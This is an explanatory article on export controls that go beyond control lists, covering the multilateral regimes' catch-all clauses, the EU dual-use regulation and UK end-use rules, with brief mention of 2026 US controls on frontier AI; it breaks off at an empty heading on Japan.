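# Export controls beyond control lists and their application to frontier AI

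## Control lists and what they leave out

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. Governments use them chiefly to keep weapons, and the means of making them, from states and groups they regard as dangerous. Most export controls rely on a control list, which is a published list of items, usually defined by technical parameters, that need a licence for export. Governments also require licences for unlisted items because of the buyer's intended use, the buyer's identity, or what an official has told the seller. They designed these requirements with nuclear, chemical and missile programmes in mind. In 2026 the United States applied them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models and the chips that train and run them. It did so in a June order on two models made by Anthropic and a November rule on data centres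 abroad.

### Basic terms

The simplest export is a shipment across a border, but emailing a design file to someone abroad usually counts as well. A re-export moves an item from one foreign country to another after it has left its country of origin, and some governments claim authority over this too. US rules also cover in-country transfers, in which an item changes hands within a single foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs controls on dual-use exports, covers all three in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule.

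China makes similar claims. In July 2026 its Ministry of Commerce barred exporters from supplying dual-use items to 14 EU entities, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall. According to Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026), the ban also prohibits organisations and individuals outside China from passing dual-use items of Chinese origin to any of the 14.

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the exporting country, which the law treats as an export. An engineer in Texas may need a licence to show controlled design data to a foreign colleague in the same office. Lawyers disagree about how far this concept applies to AI models.

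A dual-use item has both civilian and military uses. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes such items as designed for civilian purposes but usable in developing, producing or using conventional arms or weapons of mass destruction. The Chinese definition reported by Xinhua is wider because it includes services and anything that could add to military potential.

A licence is the government's permission for a transaction, which officials may grant, refuse or make subject to conditions. Exporters usually find out whether a product needs one by checking the control lists. HM Government's *UK strategic export controls 2025* states that a product needs a licence if it is on the military list, the national control list or the lists of dual-use items.

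Export controls differ in principle from sanctions. According to SIPRI, controls traditionally apply to all recipients and serve international security, while sanctions target one state or customer to change its behaviour. China's July measure fits this distinction poorly. It is based on export control law, but a ministry spokesperson presented it as a response to EU sanctions on 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong.

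### The four regimes

Lists of militarily useful goods are old. *Revising export control lists* (Evans 2014) starts with the jurist Hugo Grotius, who divided goods into those useful only in war, those useless in war and those useful in both war and peace. The Declaration of London of 1909 turned this division into three agreed lists. The declaration failed almost at once, mainly because each state could move items to a stricter list on its own authority, and during the First World War nearly all trade became contraband. From 1950 Western states coordinated their controls against the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM, which they disbanded in 1994 (Brockmann 2019, *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls*).

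Most entries on today's lists come from four groups of states, the multilateral export control regimes:

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which dates from 1975, deals with nuclear material and equipment and with dual-use goods that could help a nuclear weapons programme. It has 48 participating governments.
- The Australia Group (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons. It first met in 1985 and now consists of 42 countries and the European Union.
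- The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles, drones and other uncrewed systems able to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The G7 countries formed it in 1987, and it has 35 members.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement, COCOM's successor, has dealt since 1996 with conventional arms and related dual-use goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page names 42 participating states.

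The four regimes are informal and have no founding treaty. They decide by consensus, so a single member can block a change to a list. Each government handles licensing under its own law. Russia belongs to every regime except the Australia Group. China joined the NSG in 2004 and applied to the other three, but SIPRI reports that those applications stalled over members' concerns about China's record on proliferation.

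### How an entry is written and becomes law

An exporter has to decide whether a product fits the description in a list entry. Some entries name a substance. Participants in the Australia Group all license the export of 89 chemical weapons precursors, according to the group's *Activities* page. Other entries depend on what the maker designed the product for. The NSG's Trigger List consists of nuclear material and of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing that material. Items on the list may go only to countries that accept international nuclear safeguards on them.

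Most dual-use entries use numerical thresholds. The best-known one in the MTCR covers rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. According to Brockmann, the lists use thresholds to confine licensing to the transfers that matter most and to limit the harm to exporters' competitiveness.

A new entry starts as a proposal from a member government. In the NSG, members considering a dual-use item ask whether proliferators have sought it and whether controlling it would be feasible and useful. They look at its civilian uses, the number of possible suppliers and the quantities buyers need, and then settle the parameters. A technical group meets twice a year and advises a consultative group, which meets three times a year, and the plenary meets annually. Wassenaar's calendar is similar, with an Experts Group for the lists and a plenary that is usually in December. On these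 timetables, an unopposed proposal can pass in about a year, but a contested one may take much longer. A full review of the NSG's two lists, begun in 2010, took three years.

A change to the Wassenaar list binds exporters only once governments carry it into national law. Israel's law refers to the list as periodically updated, so a new entry takes effect there at once, as Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains. Other countries have to amend their own lists first. The European Commission usually amends the EU's list at least once a year by regulation. The Council and the European Parliament then have two months to scrutinise the regulation, according to *The EU Commission’s delegated Regulation updating Annex I* by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

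In the latest round, an international agreement took eleven and a half months to become binding in the EU. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) is dated 4 December 2025. The Commission announced the corresponding EU update on 14 September 2026 and published it on 19 November, and it took effect the next day, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a notice from AEB, a vendor of export control software. The previous round followed nearly the same schedule. The Commission adopted the regimes' 2024 decisions on 8 September 2025 and published them on 14 November (University of Liège, 2025). Including the year of negotiation, an uncontroversial item takes about two years to get from proposal to European law.

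### What lists miss

Evans argues that any export control system assumes governments can define the items to be controlled, know whom to keep them from, and control their transfer. Lists supply the definitions, but they can fail even when the definitions are precise, because designers who know the exact threshold can build products that fall just below it.

Suppose a company makes a sounding rocket, which carries research instruments into the upper atmosphere. The rocket can carry 500 kg for 320 km, so it falls in the MTCR's Category I, for which members have agreed on a strong presumption of denial whatever the purpose of the export. The company shortens the motor until the rocket can carry 500 kg only 280 km, which removes it from Category I. But it can still carry 200 kg for 340 km, and Category II includes complete systems with a range of at least 300 km regardless of payload. The export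 therefore still needs a licence, though officials now decide the case on its merits. The company then shortens the motor again, until the rocket's range is 295 km even with the lightest useful load.

The complete rocket now fits neither category. Some of its parts may be listed, but the rocket as a whole is unlisted unless another regime's entry covers it. With 500 kg aboard it might reach 230 km, which is enough for a university's research but also for an army to hit a target 200 km away. A buyer with a good workshop could perhaps lengthen the motor again.

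Governments can also reclassify a product that hasn't changed. In July 2020 the United States reinterpreted the MTCR guidelines to treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II. It did so partly to sell more of them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020).

Ordinary goods pose a different problem because they can fall outside a control list without being redesigned. In 1984 United Nations investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had obtained at least some of the precursor chemicals and materials through legitimate trade. According to the Australia Group's *History*, this finding led to the group's formation. Around 1991 the members of the NSG learned that a country with a secret nuclear weapons programme (evidently Iraq again, though the NSG does not name it) had bought dual-use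 goods not covered by the group's guidelines and used them to build equipment that was on the Trigger List. The members responded with a second list, for dual-use items. That closed the gap they had found, but one of the things they consider when deciding what to add is still whether proliferators have already sought an item, so the list tends to reflect what the last programme bought.

New technology is even harder to list. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls* attributes this to the speed of development, disagreement over the risks, and the lack of agreed technical standards that could serve as parameters. The need for consensus adds to the delay. SIPRI reports that Russia has used its position to veto new entries, and since 2022 Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals. Its members had discussed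 controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), which the EU and a number of governments have since adopted on their own. SIPRI's 2025 survey, *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, reports that a growing number of states are adopting controls this way. Such controls take effect only where governments choose to adopt them, so buyers can look for suppliers elsewhere. In June 2026, the chair of the Australia Group reported that participants had discussed AI and noted its benefits and risks.

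### What lists catch needlessly

Technical parameters describe the product but not the customer, so a listed item leaving the EU needs a licence whether the buyer is a car factory or a missile laboratory. At its December 2025 plenary, Wassenaar removed entries for certain temperature sensors and for underwater vision and light systems because members no longer considered them militarily significant. EU exporters presumably still needed licences for these goods until the November 2026 update.

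It is hard to say how much harmless trade the lists burden. The NSG states that almost all its members' refusals have concerned countries with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes, which suggests that applications to export to most other customers are approved. The paperwork still has a purpose, since Evans counts delay, added cost and a clearer view of who is buying what among the reasons for having controls. But lowering a threshold to catch more dangerous sales also catches more harmless ones, and raising it lets more of both through. Catch-all controls require a licence for unlisted items meant for a prohibited use. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium values them because they let governments keep the lists narrow and still stop a particular sale.

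### Five triggers beyond the list

A control beyond the list makes the licence depend on a fact other than the item's description. Governments use five such facts, alone or together.

An item's end use is what it will be used for. A pump may be exported to a dairy without a licence, but the same pump needs one if it is going to a nerve agent plant. End-use controls can apply to both listed and unlisted items.

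The end user is the person or organisation that will receive or use the item. China's July 2026 measure is of this type. It names 14 entities, and a dual-use item that could go to their competitors may not go to them. (The ministry's "export control list" is in this instance a list of customers and not of goods.)

An official notice tells an exporter that the authorities now require a licence for a specified transaction. In the United States, the Commerce Department's version is called an "is informed" letter. Without a notice, exporters have to judge whether they know or suspect enough to apply for a licence, and the legal standard for that judgement is called the knowledge test. The authorities need intelligence about the buyer to issue a notice, and exporters have to make inquiries to apply the knowledge test.

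A person's activity can require a licence even if no controlled item moves. For example, a government may require its citizens and companies to get permission before advising a foreign weapons programme or servicing machinery for it.

Controls triggered by foreign production cover goods that were never in the controlling country but were made abroad with its technology or with equipment derived from that technology. Semiconductors are the main example, and BIS's November 2026 rule places duties on foreign chip foundries as well as on exporters and data centres. The rule also combines triggers, since its new restrictions on advanced chips bound for an overseas data centre depend on whether the centre uses them to supply large amounts of computing power remotely and on whether its customers are headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

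## How the multilateral regimes reach unlisted items

Governments wrote catch-all controls into their own laws before any of the four regimes called for them. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative on 13 December 1990. This was four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait and before UN inspectors had examined Iraq's weapons programmes. Later revelations about those programmes strengthened the case for catch-all controls. Anthony and Bauer's *Transfer controls* quotes one author's conclusion that lax national and multilateral controls had contributed significantly to the programmes.

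The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Missile Technology* (2001) explains that the initiative applied to goods that normally needed no licence. An exporter had to get one anyway if it knew that the goods were for a nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programme, or if the department told it so. The United States began alone, followed by the EU and Australia in 1995, Japan in 1996, Argentina in 1997 and Russia in 1999. By 2001 all but a few members of the MTCR had some form of catch-all control. A 1998 proposal to replace the EU's first dual-use regulation, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(1998)257* (1998), still allowed governments to require a licence for certain unlisted items.

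The department acknowledged that some countries still had no catch-all and others used different standards, which made it harder for their investigators to work together. It also found it difficult to detect and prosecute violations when it had to prove what an exporter knew. Common rules could reduce the gaps and differences between national laws, but would not make these violations easier to detect and prosecute.

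### Adoption by the regimes, 2002 to 2004

Australia Group members agreed on a catch-all clause at their meeting in Paris on 3–6 June 2002. The group's *New measures to fight the spread of Chemical and Biological Weapons* describes it as the first such clause in any regime's public guidelines. SIPRI suggests that the members might not have agreed to it if EU law had not already included catch-alls.

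The MTCR's members decided in September 2003 to add a catch-all, according to their *Press Statement* (2003). They had become more concerned about drones, which a buyer can build from fibreglass, satellite navigation receivers and small turbofan engines. *Transfer controls and destruction programmes* (Anthony and Bauer, 2004) explains that controls based on technical specifications alone would have extended licensing to many civilian aircraft and aerospace technologies, a result that a catch-all avoided.

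A catch-all proposal failed in Wassenaar in 1999. The United States tried again in 2002 with a text based on the EU's rules. According to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter (2002), a trade newsletter, a senior US official conceded that this text was less vigorous than the original, and Russia still resisted it. Russia had had its own catch-all for three years by then, so it presumably did not object to the idea itself. The members discussed the matter at their December 2002 plenary and adopted a text a year later. Anthony and Bauer attribute the change partly to a shared fear of terrorism and perhaps also to a new way of working, in which small task forces prepared the decisions.

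The NSG was the last regime to adopt a catch-all. Its members could not reach consensus in May 2003, although most already had national catch-alls and had for years voluntarily told each other about refusals under them. In March 2004 the group's consultative body confirmed agreement on an EU proposal, according to USINFO (2004). The plenary in Göteborg adopted it later that year. The adoption date comes from the NSG's own history, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circulated to its members in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

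### The Wassenaar text

The Wassenaar Arrangement's catch-all is a one-page Statement of Understanding on Control of Non-Listed Dual-Use Items, reprinted in its *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018). It applies only to destinations under an arms embargo, which may be a binding UN Security Council embargo or a regional one that the exporting state is bound by or voluntarily observes. Members can therefore differ in which destinations the statement covers for them.

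Officials normally start the process by informing an exporter that its items "are or may be intended" for a military end-use, even in part. The exporter then needs a licence. Officials can do this when a military end-use is only possible, but an exporter that has not heard from them must notify the authorities only if it is aware that the items are intended for such a use. The authorities then decide whether to require a licence. The American initiative was stricter about exporters' knowledge, which created a licence requirement by itself.

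Each government decides for itself what "military end-use" means, with a footnote as a guide that describes it as use in conjunction with an item on the exporting state's own military list. Suppose an army under embargo orders unlisted diesel engines. The sale meets the footnote's definition if the engines are for armoured vehicles, which are on the military list, but probably not if they are for a generator that lights a barracks. A government with a broader definition could still require a licence for the generator engines. Members may also restrict exports for other public policy reasons, so the statement sets a minimum.

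Along with the statement, the members published a list of questions to help companies spot suspicious orders. The warning signs include an offer to pay in cash, an odd shipping route and unusual requests about packing or labelling. A worrying answer is a reason to examine the order more closely and perhaps call the licensing authority, but not to reject it automatically. Under guidance from 2011, companies should also check whether unlisted goods have a military end-use before shipping them to embargoed destinations. All of this is advice, and a company that ignores it may never gain the awareness that would oblige it to notify anyone.

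### The other three regimes

The clauses of the other regimes have no embargo condition. They appear in the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023).

| Regime | Trigger | Does suspicion suffice? | Binding force |
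|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | Use in connection with chemical or biological weapons activities | For officials, yes. Exporters must notify only if they are aware of the use | Political. Governments "will ensure" that their rules require a licence |
| MTCR | Use connected with missiles, drones or other uncrewed means of delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | For officials, yes. Exporters must notify only if they are aware of the use | Political. The exporter's duty to notify applies only as far as national controls allow |
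| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Use in connection with a "nuclear explosive activity" | Yes, but the clause leaves open whose suspicion counts | Political. Governments "should ensure" that their law requires a licence |

The sounding rocket whose maker cut its range to 295 km now fits neither MTCR category. If the buyer means to arm it with a chemical warhead, the MTCR and Australia Group clauses both apply. MTCR members have also agreed on a strong presumption of denial for any missile, listed or not, that they judge to be intended for delivering weapons of mass destruction. But if an army wants the rocket for conventional warheads, only the Wassenaar statement is relevant, and it applies only if the army's country is under an embargo. Without an embargo, no regime's catch-all covers the sale, and the exporting government would need a broader rule in its own law to control it.

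The NSG's clause on unlisted items has a narrower gap. Members have agreed to refuse exports of listed dual-use items both for nuclear explosives and for fuel-cycle plants that are not under IAEA safeguards, but the clause covers only explosives. It therefore does not cover an order of unlisted valves for an enrichment plant outside safeguards, unless officials can connect the plant with work on a weapon.

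Two of the regimes also cover some unlisted goods, whatever the buyer intends. Australia Group and NSG members have agreed not to let exporters evade the lists by putting a listed component inside an unlisted product. This applies when the component is the product's main element and the buyer could feasibly remove it. The Australia Group has a similar provision for whole plants designed to make a chemical or biological weapons agent or a listed precursor.

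### Resolution 1540

Regime commitments are only political, and most states belong to none of the regimes. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, by contrast, binds every UN member. The Council adopted it on 28 April 2004, a few months after the exposure of the network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had supplied nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and others. The resolution requires all states to establish and enforce domestic controls to prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. These must include end-user controls, as the NSG notes in the history circulated by the IAEA.

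States have to choose the form of those controls themselves, because the provision quoted by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium calls only for "appropriate controls over related materials". A government could check the recipients of listed goods, pay little attention to unlisted ones and still argue that it complies. The resolution does not cover conventional arms, so it adds no legal force to the Wassenaar statement. Its main effect on catch-alls has probably been indirect, because a state that needs a control system can copy the regimes' published guidelines. The NSG recommends its own guidelines for this purpose.

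### Refusals and undercutting

If one country refuses a sale, the buyer can try a supplier in another. To prevent this, members of the regimes send each other denial notifications, which report the licences they have refused. Most regimes also have a no-undercut policy, under which a member consults the government that refused a licence before approving an essentially identical export. The NSG adopted such a procedure for dual-use goods in 1992.

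The Australia Group defines "essentially identical" as the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment with the same or similar specifications and performance, sold to the same consignee. A refusal stays in effect until it expires or the government that issued it withdraws it. After consultation, the second government may still approve the sale.

The Wassenaar Arrangement has a weaker rule, under which one member's refusal doesn't oblige the others to refuse. Its *Basic Documents* (2015) require a member that approves an essentially identical transaction within three years of the refusal to inform the others, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60, by which time the goods may have left. The rule covers only items on Wassenaar's two lists of sensitive goods. The Acronym Institute recorded that members considered a mechanism for consulting each other about refusals at the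 2002 plenary, but the 2015 text still provides only for notice after approval.

These arrangements mostly do not apply to unlisted items. The Australia Group expressly excludes catch-all refusals from its no-undercut policy, though it and the Nuclear Suppliers Group encourage members to exchange information about such refusals. Wassenaar members have agreed under their statement to exchange information on relevant refusals, but with no deadline. As the U.S. Department of Commerce described it in 2001, the MTCR commitment to consult applied to items on the control list.

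The exclusion has a practical reason. When an item is unlisted, officials in other member countries may never see a licence application that they could match to one member's refusal. Suppose a member refuses to license a pump that falls just short of the listed specification, because its intelligence service suspects the buyer of making nerve agent. If the pump were listed, a manufacturer in any other member country would need a licence to sell a similar one, and its application would show officials there the same type of pump and the same buyer.

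Officials usually have no application to match when a pump is unlisted. The second manufacturer needs a licence only if its government has contacted it, or if it has learned of the buyer's plans and notified the authorities. Officials would first have to work out which companies make suitable pumps and warn them. Even if an application arrived, they would have no common list entry showing which specifications matter. They would also have to judge the buyer's intentions for themselves, and might read the evidence differently.

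Regime members may not have the evidence they need for a catch-all refusal. Brockmann points out that members need not disclose all their intelligence and often share sensitive information only with close partners. He cites a 2002 report in which the US General Accounting Office found that many NSG members did not share even basic information, and that some reported refusals late or never. Secure electronic systems have since solved part of this problem, but delegates interviewed in 2019 said geopolitics still limited what states would tell the whole membership. This matters more for catch-alls than for lists because a catch-all refusal depends heavily on information about the buyer.

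### New agreements since 2022

The consensus rule that delayed the catch-alls in 1999 and 2003 also applies to any attempt to strengthen them. When members cannot agree to list a technology, as has happened when Russia vetoed new entries, the catch-all is the only common control on it. Wassenaar's catch-all is limited to embargoed destinations and military end-uses.

The regimes are still working. The NSG issued an updated version of its dual-use guidelines in July 2023, and its history of the 2022 to 2025 plenaries mostly records reviews of good-practice documents, including guidance on intangible transfers and company compliance programmes. The Australia Group, the one regime without Russia, has agreed on new controls. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export controls on chemicals and biological agents updated*, the United States added several of them to its regulations in 2024,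 including controls on machines for automated peptide synthesis and on the toxin neosaxitoxin.

The contrast fits the view that Russia's membership is the main obstacle, but it is not strong evidence for that view. All Australia Group members have joined the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, so they have less to disagree about than states that trade in conventional arms. Consensus was also slow before 2022. Brockmann wrote in 2019 that a change to a control list frequently took two to four years.

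Like-minded governments have responded by adopting matching controls without a regime decision. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added quantum computers and certain chipmaking equipment to the US list, and allowed exports without a licence to countries that had introduced equivalent controls. These governments do not need Russia's consent, and the exemption gives others a reason to join them. But this approach relies on technical parameters that one government can copy from another. To coordinate catch-all decisions, governments would instead have to share what they know about particular buyers and agree on what it shows.

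## Controls on unlisted items in Europe, Japan and China

European governments have developed common rules on unlisted items further than the regimes have. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) applies directly in all 27 member states, although national authorities issue the licences. Its control list, Annex I, draws mainly on the lists of the four regimes. Articles 4, 5, 9 and 10 deal with dual-use items not in Annex I.

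### Article 4 and the exporter's state of mind

Article 4 applies to unlisted items that are meant, even in part, for one of these uses:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them, in any country
- a military end-use in a country under an arms embargo
- parts for military items that someone exported from a member state without a licence or in breach of one

The regulation defines military end-use narrowly. The item must be incorporated into an item on a member state's military list, be equipment for developing, making or maintaining such items, or be an unfinished product for a plant that makes them. An unlisted lathe for a factory that builds an embargoed army's armoured vehicles meets this definition, but a diesel engine for a generator that lights the army's barracks does not.

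An exporter's duties depend on what officials have told it, what it knows and what it suspects. If the national authority has informed the exporter that the items are or may be intended for one of these uses, the exporter needs a licence. If the authority has not informed it but the exporter is aware that the items are intended for such a use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. The regulation itself places no duty on an exporter that only has grounds for suspicion, but Article 4(3) allows each member state to require a licence in that case too.

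Sixteen member states have such a rule, according to the *Information Note* (2026) on national measures that the Commission published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 8 May. In Belgium the rule applies only in Flanders and Wallonia. The 11 states without one are Germany, France, the Netherlands, Spain, Poland, Portugal, Greece, Slovakia, Estonia, Cyprus and Malta.

Articles 5 and 10 use the same triggers for other purposes:

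| | Authority has informed the exporter | Exporter is aware of the use | Exporter has grounds for suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4: weapons and military uses | Licence required | Exporter must notify the authority, which decides | Licence required in 16 member states |
| Article 5: surveillance that violates human rights | Licence required | Exporter must notify the authority, which decides | Licence required in 10 member states |
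| Article 10: items on another member state's national list | Licence required | No duty | No duty |

### The same machine from Sweden and from Germany

Suppose two companies, one Swedish and one German, make the same filament-winding machine. It winds carbon fibre around a form to make light, strong tubes, which can serve as gas cylinders or rocket motor casings. The machine falls just short of the specifications in Annex I. A trading company outside the EU asks both manufacturers for a quote and says it wants to make gas cylinders for buses. It will not name the factory, and the dimensions it gives would suit missile parts better than gas cylinders for buses. Neither manufacturer has proof that the machine is meant for missiles or has heard from its government.

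The Swedish company needs a licence, because Sweden requires one when an exporter has grounds for suspecting a use covered by Article 4. This is stricter than EU law, under which even an exporter that knows about a missile programme has only to notify the authority and await a decision.

The German company may ship the machine without telling anyone, though a careful company might still call the licensing authority. The company would have to notify the authority if it learned what the buyer was planning, so asking more questions can only add to its duties.

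Sweden's decision may still affect the German sale. A member state that imposes a licence requirement under Article 4 must tell the others about the item and the end user, unless it considers the information or the transaction too sensitive. German officials must give this information due consideration and could then inform the German company that it needs a licence. If Sweden has refused a licence, Germany must also examine that refusal before approving an essentially identical export. The Australia Group, by contrast, excludes catch-all refusals from its no-undercut policy. But Germany will examine Sweden's refusal only if the German company applies for a licence, which it has no reason to do until officials contact it.

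Industry associations had complained that EU governments applied catch-all controls on unlisted items very differently. *Implementing the 2021 Recast of the EU Dual-use Regulation* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2021) describes a 2016 Commission proposal under which a catch-all decision by one member state would have applied across the EU, with a right for other states to object. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, opposed the proposal, and the final regulation relies on exchanging information instead.

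### National lists under Articles 9 and 10

Article 9 allows a member state to ban exports of unlisted dual-use items, or require a licence for them, for reasons of public security (including preventing terrorism) or human rights. Nineteen member states have told the Commission that they have such measures, but the measures vary widely. Bulgaria and the Czech Republic notified a power for the government to issue orders. Germany has a detailed national list, which German exporters have to consult as well as Annex I.

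Some entries on the German list combine a technical description with a destination. For example, certain fermenters with a capacity of 10 litres or more need a licence only if they are going to Iran or North Korea. Other entries cover nearly the whole world. Systems that store call data for the police need a licence for every destination outside the EU except a small group of close partners, such as Japan and the United States.

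Governments can add items to their national lists years before the multilateral regimes do. Germany listed monitoring centres, which police and intelligence agencies use to collect and analyse intercepted communications, in 2015. The Wassenaar Arrangement added them in 2019 and the EU in 2020, according to Bromley and Brockmann. Until the EU added them, companies elsewhere in the EU could sell monitoring centres without the licence that German companies needed.

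Article 10, which the EU introduced in 2021, only partly solves this problem. It lets one member state rely on another's published national list, but an exporter outside the listing country needs a licence only if its own authority informs it that the items may be intended for a use of concern. Poland, for example, has notified no measures under Article 9. If a Polish company exports a call-data system that is on Germany's list, it needs no licence under Article 10 unless Polish officials have informed it of such a use. Article 10 gives those officials a legal basis for acting, and the German list gives them a technical description, but they still have to find the sale and assess the buyer.

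The Commission has since tried to improve coordination. Its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) describes an electronic system through which governments can voluntarily share information on how they use the two articles.

### Article 5 and surveillance technology

The EU wrote Article 5 after a series of scandals. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and campaigners reported that European companies had sold surveillance systems to governments in the Middle East and North Africa. Some buyers' security forces had used the systems in connection with torture and arbitrary detention. According to Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026), researchers in 2013 linked the phone-hacking software FinFisher to the governments of Egypt, Bahrain, Turkmenistan and Myanmar, among others. Its maker, Gamma International, denied that the products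 the researchers had identified were FinFisher.

In 2016 the Commission proposed a catch-all for unlisted surveillance items and a separate EU control list for those that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had not agreed to list. It also proposed widening the definition of dual-use items and adding human rights language to the licensing criteria. The European Parliament supported the four proposals. The member states resisted them, along with the underlying concept of "human security", and the Council's 2019 negotiating position mentioned none of them. Some governments thought a separate EU list would undermine the multilateral regimes. According to SIPRI, states had also been unwilling to control products with real civilian uses because they feared disrupting the trade in cybersecurity tools.

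The catch-all remained, but with a much narrower definition of surveillance items than the Commission and Parliament had wanted. A procedure for publishing common decisions replaced the separate list. When one member state requires a licence for an unlisted surveillance item, the others have 30 working days to review the information, and can extend this by up to 30 more. The Commission publishes the item only if all 27 governments agree that essentially identical transactions should need a licence. Bromley and Brockmann point out that any one government can therefore block publication.

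The European Union defines a cyber-surveillance item as a dual-use item "specially designed" for the covert surveillance of people by monitoring, gathering or analysing data from computer or telecommunication systems. Article 5 covers such items when they are, or may be, intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war, even if the destination is not under an arms embargo.

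Because its definition contains no performance threshold, Article 5 is the main European example of a control built for a fast-changing digital technology. A company cannot escape it by making a product slightly slower, and it can cover a surveillance tool that nobody had thought of in 2021. The control list has lagged behind this market. SIPRI cites services that trick mobile networks into revealing a phone's location. Switzerland proposed that Wassenaar list the tools for doing this, but SIPRI considered early agreement unlikely because of political divisions among the members. Under Article 5, an EU government can require a licence for these tools without waiting for Wassenaar.

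The disadvantage is that exporters have to decide what a product is for. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), which the Commission published as a recommendation, are meant to help them. A product meets the definition only if it was designed mainly for covert surveillance, though it may have other uses. Surveillance is covert if the people being watched cannot objectively expect it. Tools for billing, marketing or network security generally fall outside the definition.

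The guidelines encourage exporters to carry out four checks:

1. Decide whether the product fits the definition of a cyber-surveillance item.
2. Assess whether someone could misuse it for repression, either alone or as part of a larger system. Warning signs include advertising that mentions covert surveillance and reports that others have misused a similar product.
3. Examine the buyer, the end user and any resellers, as well as the human rights situation in the destination. An end user with obvious links to a repressive government is a warning sign.
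4. Act on the findings, which can mean abandoning the sale, changing company policy or notifying the authorities.

It is less clear how much a company must know. The guidelines define awareness as "positive knowledge of the intended misuse" and add that a mere possibility is not enough, but they also require a company to take steps to find out. A company that does so might learn that its customer works for a police force with a record of torture, yet still have no proof of how the customer intends to use the product. In Italy or Sweden, which extend Article 5 to suspected misuse, it would probably need a licence. In Germany or France it would have no legal duty to notify anyone, although the fourth check encourages it to do so.

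The definition can be difficult to apply to facial recognition. According to the Council of the European Union, video cameras in public places are not cyber-surveillance items, but a complete system that combines them with AI could be one. Software that analyses stored video might also qualify, if its main purpose is covert surveillance. SIPRI finds this ambiguous, because people can see most of the cameras that supply the images. Companies asked for worked examples in comments on the draft guidelines, but the final version contains none. Governments and the Commission now decide case by case, in an expert group, whether an unlisted product meets the definition.

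SIPRI reported in October 2024 that governments had made only limited use of Article 5, probably in part because exporters did not understand it. Human Rights Watch argues that governments need only consider a buyer's human rights record under the regulation, and that the published data are too sparse to show whether the controls work. But its main examples are surveillance exports from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda, which it traced through licensing records. Officials had already examined and approved those sales, so a wider catch-all would not have stopped them. The European Commission announced in June 2026 that it had started evaluating the whole regulation.

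### The United Kingdom

The UK's older military end-use control closely resembles the EU's. It covers unlisted items for the same kinds of military use in embargoed countries, and parts for illegally exported arms. It applies when officials have informed the exporter of the use or the exporter is aware of it. The UK also requires exporters to contact the authorities if they only suspect that an item will be used for weapons of mass destruction.

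*The Export Control (Amendment) Order 2022* (2022) added a UK control based on the end user. It covers unlisted items that are or may be intended for the armed forces, police or intelligence services of an embargoed country, or for anyone who researches, makes or buys dual-use items on their behalf. The generator engines that fall outside the EU's definition of military end-use could therefore need a British licence. The order also made mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao embargoed destinations for this purpose. The UK government's guidance, *Military end-use controls* (last updated 18 May 2026), lists 17 such destinations, including Russia, Iran and Venezuela.

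This newer control applies only after officials inform the exporter. An exporter that learns on its own that its customer supplies the Chinese navy does not need a licence under this control, though the guidance advises it to consult the government and consider applying for one. Officials may use the control only if the export could have a serious consequence, such as a threat to national security or an act of repression. Medical goods for civilians are exempt, as are consumer goods and software on general sale.

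In one of the guidance's examples, a British company sells analytical equipment to a university laboratory in an embargoed country. The laboratory wants to study new materials for no military purpose, but other teams at the university can use the equipment, and some of them work for the armed forces. The company needs a licence if officials assess that those teams might use it and tell the company so. Few companies could find this out for themselves, which is a good reason to leave the decision to officials. But officials have to learn of the sale in time, and according to the guidance they most often do so when a company applies for a licence anyway or when customs officers detain a shipment. A company that neither applies nor has a shipment detained may never receive a notice, particularly if it sends technology by email.

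According to UK guidance, export controls generally do not apply to transfers of knowledge or other activity wholly within the UK, except in some cases involving weapons of mass destruction. The EU does not control deemed exports as such, but since 2021 it has controlled technical assistance to residents of non-EU countries who are temporarily in the EU. This control normally applies only if officials have informed the provider that the assistance relates to a listed item meant for one of the uses in Article 4. Seven member states have extended the control to unlisted items, though Belgium's measure applies only in Flanders.

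### Japan

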